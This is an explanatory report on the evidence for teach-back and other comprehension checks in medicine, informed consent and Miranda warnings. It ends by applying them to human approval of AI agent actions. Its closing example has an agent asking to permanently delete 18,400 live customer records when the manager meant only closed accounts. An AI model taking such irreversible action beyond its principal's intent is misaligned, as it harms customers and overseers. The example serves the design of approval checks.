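Researchers usually study teach-back by randomly assigning patients to receive either the ordinary explanation or one that includes teach-back, then testing both groups later. The results favour teach-back more often than not, but many of the trials are small, and few tested teach-back on its own.

### The newest reviews

*Teach-Back in Clinical Communication* (Vick, Pace and colleagues, 2026) reviewed randomised trials with adult patients and their caregivers. According to the summary in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026), the review found no consistent effect on knowledge. Teach-back did seem to improve self-efficacy (a person's confidence that they can do what is needed) and how well people kept up recommended health behaviours. Results varied widely between trials, and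 the certainty of these findings was low to very low, so better trials could easily overturn them.

More confidence without more knowledge may help a patient who knows what to eat but doubts they can stick to the diet. It would not help someone who has misunderstood a payment and is about to approve it.

Şenol and colleagues' review covers nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants, most of them parents looking after a child's health at home. They rated their certainty about each kind of result as very low, low, moderate or high. Only the finding that parents made fewer mistakes in measuring medicine was rated moderate. Their certainty was low for effects on parents' knowledge of medicines and on asthma control, and very low for tooth care, diabetes self-care and mothers' confidence. They also assessed 14 individual results for risk of bias and rated none as low-risk.

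### Measuring a child's medicine

The evidence on medicines comes from three American trials. Yin and colleagues (2008) and Li and colleagues (2020) recruited parents in emergency departments, while Carroll and colleagues (2024) recruited parents whose children were going home from a hospital ward. The table gives the main results, as Şenol and colleagues report them.

| Trial | What the teach-back group received besides teach-back | What the researchers measured | Teach-back group | Standard care |
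| :--- | :--- | :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Yin, 245 parents | Plain language, picture instructions, a demonstration, a standard dosing tool | Dose of a daily medicine wrong by more than 20% | 5.4% | 47.8% |
| Li, 149 parents | Plain language, a simplified handout, a dosing syringe | Parent could give a safe dose of a painkiller | 71% | 45% |
| Carroll, 198 parents | Picture instructions, a demonstration, a show-back | Any dosing error at home | 30.4% | 54.2% |

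Carroll and colleagues watched parents measure a dose at home about two days after leaving hospital. Doses were off by an average of 1.0% in the teach-back group and 3.3% in the other group, so most of the errors were probably small. Parents in the teach-back group were also more likely to state the right dose (93.4% against 79.7%) and to name two side effects (78.9% against 18.8%). They were no better at saying what the medicine was called, what it was for, how often to give it or how to store it.

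Yin and colleagues did not count small dosing errors and still found a very large difference between the groups. The difference was smaller but still substantial for medicines that parents gave only when needed. For these, 15.6% of the teach-back group got the dose wrong, compared with 40.0% of the others.

The result from Li and colleagues is less reliable. Two or three days after the visit, they got answers from only 35 of the 66 parents in the teach-back group and 62 of the 83 in the other group. If every parent they failed to reach had got the dose wrong, the scores would have been nearly the same, at 38% and 34%. That assumption is harsh, but the parents who answered the phone may well be the ones who paid attention during the visit.

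All three teams tested teach-back as part of a package. A parent with a clear picture and a marked syringe might measure the right dose without explaining anything to a nurse, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the teach-back. An asthma trial by Eakin and colleagues (2020) is an extreme case. They followed 398 young children, and those whose families received home visits, support calls and education had much lower odds of going to hospital. Eakin and colleagues didn't mention teach-back in the title or abstract of their main report, and Şenol and colleagues had to check the trial's protocol to confirm that the home educators used it.

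### When teach-back is the only difference

Chen and colleagues (2018) came closest to isolating the effect of teach-back. They taught 85 parents and other caregivers how much fluoride toothpaste to use for a child aged one to six. All of them saw visual aids, and 43 also did a teach-back to confirm the amount. The visual aids brought the amounts closer to the ideal. The teach-back group came slightly closer than the others, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.40).

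The trial had so few participants that it could have missed a modest benefit. There was also little misunderstanding for teach-back to reveal, because someone who has just seen a picture of the right amount of toothpaste is unlikely to misunderstand it. The patient who thought losartan replaced amlodipine had instructions that were much easier to misunderstand.

Zelhagh and colleagues (2026) compared teach-back with another active way of teaching. They divided 60 Iranian children with type 1 diabetes into three groups. The children and their mothers had four teach-back sessions, multimedia lessons or the hospital's routine education. A month later, the teach-back group scored about 25 points higher on self-care than the routine group, but less than two points higher than the multimedia group, a gap that could be due to chance. The children's average long-term blood sugar result fell from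 about 8.5% to 5.6% with teach-back and to 5.7% with multimedia. Şenol and colleagues doubt that brief lessons caused such large drops. Even if they did, the multimedia lessons worked about as well as teach-back.

A Brazilian trial was also inconclusive. Schade and colleagues (2026) taught the caregivers of 78 preschool children about tooth brushing, with or without teach-back. A week later, children in the teach-back group had fewer teeth with visible plaque only if their caregivers had a particular psychological profile. A benefit found in one subgroup of a small trial is often due to chance.

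Griffey and colleagues (2015) ran a more encouraging trial with 408 adult emergency patients who had low health literacy. They trained nurses to use teach-back when giving discharge instructions to about half of the patients. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) reports that those patients understood their medicines, self-care and follow-up instructions better than patients who received standard care, but were no more satisfied. This was a fairly large trial of a simple procedure, and Talevski and colleagues rated its quality as high. Teach-back may have most to offer in settings like emergency departments, where patients hear a lot of new information in a hurry.

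### Why earlier reviews were more favourable

Clinicians often hear a more favourable account. The slides for Coleman's 2026 talk *Does that make sense?* associate teach-back with better knowledge, adherence, diabetes control and quality of life, and with up to 45% fewer hospital readmissions. Coleman cites published reviews for these claims, including one in which Talevski and colleagues concluded that teach-back was effective in 19 of 20 studies.

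Only nine of the 20 studies were randomised trials, and Talevski and colleagues rated seven of the 20 as weak. Several studies compared patients before and after a hospital introduced teach-back. In one of these, patient satisfaction rose from 29.7% to 77.3%, but the nurses had built teach-back into hourly visits, during which they explained the side effects of medicines. Patients may simply have liked the extra information and attention.

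"Effective" also covered any outcome that a study's researchers had chosen, including happiness. In an Iranian trial, women with breast cancer scored 62.9 on a happiness scale after teach-back, compared with 29.8 in the control group. But the teach-back group had eight to eleven sessions of an hour and a half to two hours each, at least twelve hours in total, with a researcher who taught them to manage their illness. A nurse can therefore learn almost nothing from the trial about a one-minute check at the bedside.

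Reviewers who count successes must also decide how to classify mixed or borderline results. Morony and colleagues (2018) tested teach-back with 637 callers to an Australian telephone health service. Talevski and colleagues list the callers' confidence and knowledge of services as improved, although neither result quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06 for both). In a study of 171 people with diabetes, Kandula and colleagues (2011) found that adding teach-back to a lesson improved recall immediately afterwards but made no difference two weeks later. That result could count as a success or a failure, depending on how long patients needed to remember the information.

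Ha Dinh, Bonner and colleagues (2016) were less positive in an earlier review of 12 studies of people with chronic diseases, *The effectiveness of the teach-back method on adherence and self-management*. They supported using teach-back, but noted that the benefits were not always statistically significant and that there was little evidence people remembered more in the long run. Five studies reported fewer readmissions or hospital stays, but these reductions were not always significant either.

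*Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern for heart patients. It covers 18 studies, of which only five were randomised trials. Patients' knowledge and self-care improved fairly consistently, but the results for readmissions were mixed. Heart failure can send patients back to hospital even when they understand every instruction. A rural hospital reported 37% fewer readmissions within 30 days after it introduced a care plan that included teach-back, whereas White and colleagues (2013) found that patients with heart failure remembered more but saw no significant drop in readmissions.

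The older and newer reviewers disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Most studies lean towards teach-back, and reviewers who count those studies reach a favourable conclusion. Reviewers who stick to randomised trials and assess how reliable each result is are more cautious. The cautious reading is the better guide, because a hospital that introduces teach-back wants to know what teach-back will add to everything else it is doing.

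### Consent to surgery

An operation is a better comparison for an approval request than a course of tablets, because the patient has to understand what will happen before saying yes. In *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), Fink, Prochazka and colleagues tested repeat-back, a step in which patients tell the clinician what they have understood about their operation. The study included nearly 600 patients in American veterans' hospitals who were about to have one of four operations, such as a hip replacement or gallbladder removal. All of them went through a computer-based consent process, which included repeat-back for about half of them.

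On a later questionnaire, patients who had done the repeat-back scored about 71%, compared with 68% for the others. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the repeat-back group still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong on average. Some of the questions may have covered facts that patients hadn't been asked to repeat. A clinician who wants a patient to know a particular risk should therefore ask about that risk rather than rely on a general repeat-back.

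In *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent for Medical and Surgical Procedures* (2020), Glaser, Nouri and colleagues reviewed 60 interventions and counted how many significantly improved understanding compared with the standard consent process. All three that used a conversation with teach-back or with test questions and feedback did, as did 11 of 13 interactive computer programs, 15 of 27 videos and other audiovisual aids, and 6 of 14 written aids.

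All three succeeded, but three is a small number, and a gain as small as the one in Fink and colleagues' trial is enough to count as a success. The contrast between interactive and passive methods may be the stronger finding. Most of the computer programs worked, but fewer than half of the written aids did. This is useful to anyone designing a check for software, since a program can ask people to respond without a clinician present.

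Surgeons who argue for teach-back also cite evidence from outside surgery. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites White and colleagues' heart failure study as an example of success with informed consent. But the 276 patients in that study were learning to look after themselves, and the researchers tested their recall about a week after they left hospital. Remembering instructions such as weighing yourself every morning is different from understanding an operation well enough to agree to it.

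### Self-ratings, and what counts as a teach-back

Patients in these trials usually know whether they have had special teaching, and this can affect their answers when researchers ask how well they understand or how confident they feel. In an Egyptian trial, for example, Ghoneim and Fathalla (2018) found that mothers of children with heart defects were more confident after teach-back. Şenol and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be high because the mothers rated their own confidence.

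*The Use of Teach Back at Hospital Discharge to Support Self-Management* compared stroke patients who received a teach-back and a structured discharge letter with patients who went through the standard procedure. A week after going home, the teach-back group felt they understood their medicines better, but there were no significant differences in what patients knew about new or changed medicines, or in whether they took them. If the study had measured only how well patients felt they understood, the intervention would have looked successful. However, this was a feasibility study, so it could easily have missed a real difference in knowledge.

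Researchers also define teach-back differently. In *Definitions and use of the teach-back method in healthcare consultations with patients* (2021), Shersher, Haines and colleagues reviewed the definitions and called for a standard one, partly so that others can repeat the studies. Şenol and colleagues accepted only trials that used the full procedure, including the recheck. Their database searches missed three of their nine trials, perhaps because researchers use so many names for the method. They found those three by following citations.

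Even with an agreed definition, clinicians may not do what the researchers planned. AAFP cites a study in which 59% of primary care physicians said they used teach-back when explaining bowel cancer screening, but only 11% did so when researchers observed them. Rosa and colleagues found that studies of heart patients often did not report how staff had prepared or whether they had followed the method. Trials may have underestimated what proper teach-back can do if staff did not follow the method, for example if half the nurses merely asked "Any questions?"

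### Teaching and detecting

AHRQ claims that teach-back is the only way to be sure a patient has understood, and that it "solidifies the information". Most trials can't separate how well teach-back detects misunderstanding from how well it teaches, because researchers test what people know or do only after the teach-back is over.

Suppose 200 parents take home a medicine, and a researcher randomly chooses half of them to do a teach-back. Ten parents in each group misunderstand the dose at first. Through the teach-back, the nurse finds and corrects eight of the ten misunderstandings in that group. The next day, 98% of the teach-back group know the right dose, compared with 90% of the other group.

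Now suppose every parent understands the dose, but ten in each group would normally forget it overnight. The teach-back reveals no misunderstandings, but saying the dose aloud helps eight of the ten remember it. The next day, the scores are again 98% and 90%, so a researcher who tests the parents only then can't tell which of these things happened.

Either result is good for the children. An approver, however, decides straight away, so they need a check that reveals a misunderstanding while they can still refuse. Helping them remember a payment next week won't stop them from approving the wrong one now. The trials provide very little evidence about how well teach-back reveals misunderstandings in time.

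Teach-back may detect misunderstandings well even when trial results are weak. If only three patients in a hundred have misunderstood, a perfect check can raise the share who understand by three percentage points at most. A trial with 85 people, like the one about toothpaste, would almost certainly miss a difference of that size, though it would matter a great deal if each misunderstanding led to the wrong operation.

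Reviewers have added to the gap through their choice of studies. In *Use and Effectiveness of the Teach-Back Method in Patient Education* (2019), Yen and Leasure treated teach-back as an educational intervention and excluded studies that had used it to measure understanding. That was reasonable for a review of patient education, but the excluded studies are the ones that might show how often teach-back reveals a mistake.

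A few researchers have counted the mistakes that the check revealed. Press and colleagues (2011) taught 42 hospital patients with asthma or chronic lung disease to use an inhaler and had them demonstrate it. According to Talevski and colleagues, 86% did it correctly after one round and everyone did after a second. So about six patients would have gone home with the wrong technique if nobody had watched them after the first round. Inhaler technique suits this kind of check because an observer can see each step, whereas what somebody believes about a payment is harder to observe.

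Checks made in conversation found mistakes in about half the answers in Schillinger's small sample, but apparently found none when Feinberg and colleagues recorded trainee doctors after training. These counts don't show how well the checks worked, because they leave out the mistakes that the checks missed.

The medicine trials roughly show how many people make mistakes after passing a teach-back. Before leaving the emergency department, the parents in Li and colleagues' teach-back group confirmed the correct dose to a member of staff. Two or three days later, 10 of the 35 who could be reached did not give a safe dose. In Carroll and colleagues' trial, 24 of 79 parents made some dosing error at home, even though the programme had included an explanation and a demonstration. Some of these parents had probably forgotten or measured carelessly, but others may never have understood, and nobody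 tested them soon enough to tell.

To measure how well teach-back detects misunderstanding, a researcher would have to test each person twice. First, the person would do the teach-back, and a clinician would record whether they had understood, without correcting them. Then, before they had time to forget, they would do the real task or a close imitation of it, and somebody who hadn't heard the teach-back would mark it. The researcher could then work out what share of the people who got the task wrong had also failed the teach-back. Any patients who were still mistaken would be corrected before going home.

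Davis, Wolf and colleagues came close to this design with their pill-counting test, but their spoken check was a single question with no follow-up. A good teach-back would therefore probably have caught more of the mistakes.

The same study design would also reveal false alarms, which trials of teach-back rarely report. Some people understand an instruction but explain it badly because they are nervous, speak another language at home or leave out what seems obvious to them. A false alarm with a patient adds a minute of unnecessary explanation. An approver who fails a check on a legitimate request may hold up somebody's work, and after enough delays people will look for a way around the check.

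## Writing and scoring comprehension questions

A clinician who asks a poor question in a teach-back can follow it with a better one, but the person who wrote a questionnaire usually isn't there to do that. A weak written question is also hard to notice afterwards, because nearly everyone gets it right and seems to have understood.

### Questions that copying can't answer

Suppose a patient is having an operation at 2 p.m., and the hospital's letter reads, "Fast for six hours before your operation. You may drink water until two hours before it." The question "For how many hours must you fast?" has the same weakness as asking on which day to take the tablet. A patient who doesn't know that fasting means not eating can copy "six" from the letter and then eat lunch before the operation.

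The table shows four ways to write a better question. Anderson recommended two of them, changing the vocabulary and asking about a new case.

| Method | Question | Right answer |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Change the vocabulary | "How long must you go without food?" | Six hours |
| Ask for an inference | "By what time must you finish breakfast?" | 8 a.m. |
| Ask about a new case | "At 11 a.m. a friend offers you some soup. Can you have it?" | No |
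| Make a statement false by changing one word | "True or false: you may drink coffee until two hours before your operation." | False |

Changing the vocabulary takes the least effort, but the letter contains only two numbers, so a patient who doesn't know what "fast" means still has an even chance of picking the right one. The new words also need to be simpler than the old ones, or the question will test whether the patient knows the new words.

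To answer the breakfast question, the patient has to know what fasting is and count back six hours from 2 p.m. Some patients will understand the letter but get the subtraction wrong. The hospital needs to know about either mistake, since both lead to a late breakfast. But explaining fasting again won't help someone who can't do the subtraction, so it helps to ask how the patient got the answer.

The soup question is fair because patients can answer it from the letter, since soup is food and isn't water. A question about chewing gum would be unfair because the letter doesn't mention gum, so two patients who understood the letter perfectly could give different answers. One way to find unfair questions is to have a few people who know the subject each answer all the questions on their own, then drop any question on which they disagree.

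False statements need the same care. If a patient may drink water until two hours before an operation, the statement "You may drink water until three hours before your operation" looks false, but a careful reader could call it true because the patient may drink up to that point.

People can answer some questions correctly without reading the text. Relias Media's *Study suggests clarity in informed consent* lists some true-or-false statements that researchers used in a study of cocaine use. One was "There are no possible risks or discomforts associated with my participation". Hardly anyone would believe that of a drug study, even without reading the consent form. Another statement, that the participant would receive individual counselling once a week, is a much better test because people can't work out the answer from common sense. A question writer can tell the two kinds apart by trying the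 questions on people who haven't seen the text, as Royer and Cunningham's colleague did with the secretaries.

### The sentence verification technique

Royer, Hastings and Hook (1979), in *A Sentence Verification Technique for Measuring Reading Comprehension*, built a whole reading test out of reworded sentences and one-word changes. For each sentence in a passage, they wrote four test sentences. These are from a passage for eight- or nine-year-olds:

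| Type | Example | Right answer |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Original | "One drift was piled against the garage door." | Old |
| Paraphrase | "One mound blocked the entrance to the garage." | Old |
| Meaning change | "One drift was piled against the cellar door." | New |
| Distractor | "If it kept snowing the schools would be closed next week." | New |

A child reads the passage, turns the page and sees one of the four versions of a sentence. The child marks it "old" if it means the same as something in the passage, and "new" if it doesn't. A child who only matches words will correctly accept the original and reject the distractor, but will tend to reject the paraphrase because its words are new. The same child will tend to accept the meaning change, which keeps nearly all the original words.

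In the first experiment, 21 fifth graders and 33 sixth graders in Illinois (aged about 10 to 12) spent a day practising. The next day they read passages that their teachers had chosen as two grades too easy, about right, or two grades too hard for the average child in the class. The children read each 12-sentence passage twice before judging 16 test sentences.

The children did worse as the passages got harder. Fifth graders judged 83% of sentences correctly on the easy passages, 77% on the average ones and 70% on the hard ones. For sixth graders, the figures were 79%, 71% and 68%. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 20 fourth graders and 22 sixth graders. Children who did better on the task also tended to score higher on standard reading tests, with correlations of 0.73 in the first experiment and 0.49 in the second.

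The first experiment's results for each type of sentence are more revealing. A child who guessed would get half of each type right.

| Readers and passage | Original | Paraphrase | Meaning change | Distractor |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Fifth grade, easy | 93% | 67% | 74% | 97% |
| Fifth grade, average | 89% | 54% | 73% | 90% |
| Fifth grade, hard | 80% | 56% | 54% | 92% |
| Sixth grade, easy | 88% | 72% | 67% | 88% |
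| Sixth grade, average | 86% | 62% | 52% | 86% |
| Sixth grade, hard | 78% | 65% | 46% | 84% |

On the hard passages, fifth graders scored close to chance on paraphrases and meaning changes. Their overall score of 70% came mostly from the other two types, which can be answered by matching words. Paraphrases and meaning changes are therefore the better choice when a test has room for only a few questions.

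Flaws in the sentences may explain some of the low scores. A drift piled against a garage door doesn't necessarily block the entrance, so a child could reasonably have marked that paraphrase "new". Royer and colleagues wrote their sentences by intuition and acknowledged that the technique needed proper rules for writing them.

The pattern of mistakes can also suggest what is going wrong. Someone who reads word by word would do well on originals and distractors but badly on paraphrases and meaning changes. Someone who relies on general knowledge and pays little attention to the words would accept originals and paraphrases but miss the meaning changes, and might also accept distractors because they fit the theme of the passage. These two readers are hypothetical, and the experiments did not look for them.

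The technique doesn't test inference, which is an important limit when people are about to act on what they have read. They judge only whether a sentence matches the passage, so a patient could pass without working out that breakfast has to end by 8 a.m.

### Allowing for people who say yes

Percentage scores can mislead when people lean towards one answer. If half the test sentences are old and half are new, someone who marks everything "old" gets 50% without reading anything. Among people who do read, one may mark a sentence "old" if it seems faintly familiar, while another does so only when certain. They could be equally good at telling old from new and still get different percentages.

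Signal detection theory, a set of methods for studying decisions made under uncertainty, separates the ability from the leaning. It uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of old sentences that the person correctly marks "old", and the false alarm rate is the share of new sentences that they wrongly mark "old". The measure of ability, called d′ ("d prime"), is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

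The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, larger proportions become positive, and smaller ones become negative.

Suppose a reader marks 90% of the old sentences "old", but also 20% of the new ones. Since z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.2) is −0.84, d′ is 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.1. A more cautious reader who marks only 53% of the old sentences and 2% of the new ones "old" also has a d′ of about 2.1, but gets about 75% of the answers right, while the first reader gets 85%.

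If someone says "old" to every sentence, both rates are 1. Because z(1) is infinite, researchers usually adjust such scores slightly, for example by counting 8 out of 8 as 7.5 out of 8. With equal numbers of old and new sentences, the adjusted rates are the same and d′ is 0. An approver who allows every request would also score 0, however many of the requests deserved approval.

The formula also shows how much the easy sentences inflate a reader's score. If we treat the fifth graders as a single reader of the hard passages, their d′ is about 2.2 on originals and distractors but about 0.25 on paraphrases and meaning changes, which is barely better than guessing.

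In their second experiment, Royer and colleagues had fourth and sixth graders read some of the same passages. On the easier ones, both groups judged 84% of sentences correctly, but average d′ was 2.50 for the sixth graders and 1.38 for the fourth graders. The researchers concluded that d′ showed a difference between the groups that was not visible in the percentages.

The arithmetic is a better reason to use d′ than that example, which is weaker than it looks. On the harder passages that both groups read, the percentages differed (81% and 75%), but d′ was nearly the same (1.36 and 1.26). The d′ of 1.38 is also hard to reconcile with the formula. When half the sentences are old, a reader who gets 84% right must have a d′ of about 2 or more, whichever answer they tend to favour.

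d′ isn't useful when it is calculated from one person's answers to three or four questions, because a single slip changes the rates too much. d′ is more useful for testing a text on a group of readers. Royer and colleagues suggest that people who write instructions for industry or the armed forces could set a target, such as 2.0, and revise the text until readers reach it. For a short check on one person, it is enough to mix true statements with false ones, so that a person who always says yes can't pass.

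### Passing by luck

Someone who guesses at random on three yes-or-no questions has a one in eight chance of getting them all right (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%). With four options per question, the chance is one in 64 (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.6%). If the pass mark allows one mistake, a guesser's chance of passing rises to 50% with the yes-or-no questions and 15.6% with the four-option ones.

These figures assume that the guesser can't rule anything out. If two of the four options in each question are obviously wrong, the chance of getting all three right goes back up to 12.5%. Question writers also give answers away by accident. The right option is often the longest, because the writer has added qualifications to make it strictly true, and an option that says "may cause" is more likely to be right than one that says "always causes". Options should be about the same length, equally cautious, and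 believable to someone who hasn't understood.

Even good answer options change what a question measures. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials points out that a multiple-choice question contains its own answer, so people only have to recognise it. They may therefore score higher than if they had to recall the answer.

People can also pick an option for the wrong reason. At a workshop reported in the Institute of Medicine's *Informed Consent and Health Literacy* (2015), the geriatrician Rebecca Sudore described a form on which patients choose how much treatment they want if they become seriously ill. One of her patients had ticked "limited additional interventions". When Sudore asked what that meant, the patient said, "I only want to be on machines for a few days." But the option rules out a breathing tube altogether and includes no time limit.

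### Explaining and recognising: the Miranda tests

Before American police question a suspect in custody, they have to give the Miranda warnings, named after a 1966 Supreme Court case. The warnings cover the right to silence, the use of statements in court, the right to a lawyer before and during questioning, and the right to a free lawyer for those who can't afford one. Suspects can give up these rights, but only if they know what they are giving up.

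The psychologist Thomas Grisso wanted to know whether young suspects understood warnings about their rights. Grisso (1979) explains in *Competence of Juveniles to Waive Rights* that every way of asking has a weakness. Young people who express themselves badly may understand a warning but fail to explain it. If they only have to recognise the right meaning, they may choose it without fully understanding the warning. Grisso's team therefore used more than one test.

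In the paraphrase test, an examiner read out each of the four warnings, showed it on a card and asked the young person to say it in their own words. If the answer was vague, or repeated phrases from the warning, the examiner asked a standard follow-up question. Each answer scored 2 for adequate, 1 for doubtful and 0 for inadequate. In the recognition test, the examiner read out three other sentences for each warning, and the young person said of each sentence whether it meant the same as the warning. A third test asked for definitions of six words from the warnings, such as "consult" and "interrogation".

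The team tested 431 people aged 10 to 16, most of them in a detention centre in St Louis County. The last 105 also took the recognition test. The table compares the two formats for each warning.

| Warning | Adequate paraphrase (431 people) | All three recognition answers right (105 people) |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Right to silence | 89.3% | 60.0% |
| Statements can count against you in court | 63.1% | 55.2% |
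| Lawyer before and during questioning | 29.9% | 31.4% |
| Free lawyer | 85.6% | 40.0% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, since getting three answers right is harder than getting one right, and a guesser would get all three right 12.5% of the time. The warning about a free lawyer still stands out because it was the second easiest to paraphrase but the second hardest to recognise. Many young people who otherwise did well agreed that it meant the court would appoint a social worker. When paraphrasing, they could presumably say "they'll get you someone if you can't pay" and satisfy the examiner, who had no reason to ask what kind of person they meant.

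Paraphrasing caught a different kind of mistake. Some young people thought the right to silence meant that they had to be silent. Others thought "anything you say" referred to swearing or lying, and that the court would punish them for disrespect. Few question writers would think of that, but Grisso's team discovered it by collecting paraphrases in a pilot study. The team then favoured false statements based on mistakes people had really made.

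The most useful rule for writing false statements and wrong options is probably to base them on mistakes people really make. The writer first asks a small group to explain the text in their own words, then turns their common mistakes into options. PAR's commercial test for adults follows the same idea, with 25 true-or-false questions about common misconceptions. It also asks people to paraphrase the warning the police gave them, because the wording varies from place to place.

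Among the young people who took both tests, paraphrase and recognition scores correlated moderately (0.55), so many people would pass one test and do poorly on the other. Testing recognition takes less effort than testing paraphrase, but it works better as a supplement than as a replacement.

To write the rules for scoring paraphrases, lawyers and psychologists sorted sample answers until they agreed on what counted as adequate, then revised the rules after outside experts had reviewed them. Trained scorers who followed the rules reached very similar totals, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. But in *Miranda Rights Comprehension Instruments*, a review of the revised tests, Frumkin and Sellbom raise problems with the rules for scoring paraphrases.

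Even when scorers agree, they still have to decide what counts as a pass. Only 20.9% of the young people gave adequate paraphrases of all four warnings, so about four-fifths failed by that standard. Under a more lenient standard, which fails only those who gave an inadequate answer to at least one warning, 55.3% failed. Consent research has the same problem. People in a Romanian study, *Understanding Informed Consent*, averaged 6.81 out of 8, but nobody has established what score on that test is high enough. An average also doesn't show which questions people got wrong, and someone can score highly without understanding the main risk.

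Hearing the warnings many times doesn't seem to help people understand them much better. In *Then and Now*, Riggs Romaine (2008) compared Grisso's results with those of 183 young offenders tested about 25 years later, who had probably heard the warnings many times on television. The later group understood the warnings no better, and did worse on some measures. As in the 1970s, those with more experience of the police did not score higher. The two groups differed in other ways, including where they lived, so the comparison can't show exactly what effect television had. But the results don't support the courts' assumption that familiar words would be better understood.

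Some people have a reason to fail comprehension questions. Grisso describes a 1975 case in which a court tried all three kinds of question on a boy who had confessed. He couldn't define "rights" properly, and then accepted a wrong definition as correct. When someone read him the warning about consulting a lawyer and asked what it meant, he said that if you want a lawyer to defend you, you have to tell him what it's about. The court recognised that the boy might gain from seeming not to understand, but still seriously doubted his competence.

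### Asking again until the answers are right

In the "teach to goal" method, researchers explain and recheck, as in a teach-back, until the person answers every question correctly. *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* (Sudore and colleagues, 2006) reports a test of the method during recruitment for a trial of forms that record people's wishes about future medical care.

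UCSF's *Low literacy increases risk of death and misunderstanding of medical consent forms* (2006) describes a study of 204 people aged 50 or over, 40% of whom had limited literacy. A researcher read them a simple consent form in English or Spanish, then asked seven true-or-false questions. If someone got any wrong, the researcher reread the relevant part of the form and asked the missed questions again, for up to six rounds.

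In *“Teach-to-Goal” to Better Assess Informed Consent Comprehension among Incarcerated Clinical Research Participants* (2017), Ahalt, Sudore and colleagues used a similar method with 129 older people in jail, asking them nine questions and allowing up to three attempts.

| Answered everything correctly | Sudore and colleagues | Ahalt and colleagues |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| At the first attempt | 28% | 45.7% |
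| By the second attempt | 80% | 89.9% |
| By the last attempt | 98% | 96.9% |

The first row is the strongest argument for asking questions at all. In the jail study, 70 of the 129 people got something wrong at first, even though experienced staff had just read them a form written for ten-year-olds, with no time limit. Four people never passed, although they had been ready to sign.

The later rows are harder to interpret because anyone told that their answer to a true-or-false question was wrong then knows the right answer. Someone who understood nothing could pass the second round of Sudore's test by switching every answer they had got wrong.

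Even someone who answered by tossing a coin would probably pass eventually, because they would only have to repeat the questions they had missed. Their chance of having all seven right would be 0.8% after one round, 13% after two, 39% after three and 90% after six. So a final pass rate of 98% is a poor measure of how many people understood.

Guessing alone doesn't explain these results. Far more people passed at once (28%) than would have by luck (0.8%), and the researcher reread the form between rounds, which must have helped some people. But we can't tell from the results how many learned the content and how many learned only the answers. To find out, the researcher would need to ask a new question on the same point. For example, if someone wrongly said that they couldn't leave the study, the researcher could explain again and then ask, "You've done the first interview and don't want to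 do the second. What happens?"

Fresh questions also help when many people are tested. If everyone in a clinic or company gets the same questions, the answers spread, and staff who want to be helpful may start to explain only what the questions cover. A test writer can slow this down by keeping several versions and changing details, such as the time of the operation.

### People who fail for the wrong reason

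In Sudore and colleagues' study, people with lower literacy needed more rounds, even though the researcher read everything aloud. Black participants also needed more rounds, after the researchers adjusted for education and literacy. Sudore suggested that distrust of medical research might be part of the reason, but the study didn't measure distrust. According to UCSF, everyone who was fluent in English or Spanish but had grown up speaking another language needed more than one round.

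Some people who answer a question wrongly will have misunderstood the form, but others may have understood it and stumbled over the question. "True or false: you cannot leave the study once it has started" can confuse even a confident reader, because the correct answer, "false", negates a sentence that is already negative. "Can you leave the study after it starts?" tests the same point more simply. If somebody fails a written question, asking about the same point aloud is a quick way to tell whether the text or the question was the problem.

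What happens after someone fails the last attempt depends on the purpose of the check. Researchers can turn the volunteer away, and many do. The protocol for *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans*, which uses the same consent process, excludes anyone who can't pass after three attempts. This protects people from joining a study they don't understand, but it also keeps those with poor memory or weak literacy out of research that might have helped people like them. Ahalt and colleagues worried that excluding even four people might have left dementia underrepresented in their study. Where many people fail, they recommend considering other designs, such as having a legally appointed representative give consent.

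A later trial tried not to exclude such people. *Engaging English- and Spanish-speaking older adults with and without possible cognitive impairment* describes a plan to recruit older people who may have memory or thinking problems, along with the relatives or friends who care for them. Staff read a simple, large-print form aloud, then explain and ask again until the person understands.

A hospital can't turn people away as freely as a researcher can. A patient who can't work out when to stop eating still needs the operation, so the hospital has to find another way to keep them safe. It could write "Finish breakfast by 8 a.m. on Tuesday" on the letter, or ring the patient's daughter. If many patients get the same question wrong, the hospital should change the letter for everyone.

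## Choosing what to ask of someone who approves an AI agent's action

A hospital that sends the same letter many times can rewrite a sentence that confuses people, but an AI agent may send its approver a request that nobody has seen before. Whoever designs the check therefore has to ask the approver for a kind of response that would reveal a misunderstanding of almost any request.

### What the approver has to know

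Suppose the manager of an online appliance shop tells an agent to delete the shop's old customer records. The manager is thinking of people who have closed their accounts. The agent searches the database, finds the date of each customer's last order, and sends this request:

> This action would delete old customer records from shop-live. "Old" means no order since 1 January 2024, which matches 18,400 customers. It would also delete their invoices and warranties. Backups are kept for seven days. Do you want to allow this?

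Shop-live is the database behind the shop's website, and shop-test is a test copy of it. To decide sensibly, the manager needs to know six things.

| What the manager needs to know | The answer for this request |
| :--- | :--- |
| What the agent will do | Delete records, not hide or archive them |
| What it will do it to | The live database, not the test copy |
| How far the action reaches | 18,400 customers, with their invoices and warranties |
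| Who it affects | Anyone who hasn't ordered since the start of 2024, including people whose warranties are still running |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Only for seven days, from a backup |
| Whether it matches the instruction | No, because the manager meant closed accounts |

Mozannar and colleagues have an AI model decide which of their agent's actions need approval. The model considers whether an action could be hard to undo, affect people's safety or security, damage data or privacy, or affect anyone else. It would rightly send the manager the deletion request, but none of its criteria covers whether the manager asked for this deletion.

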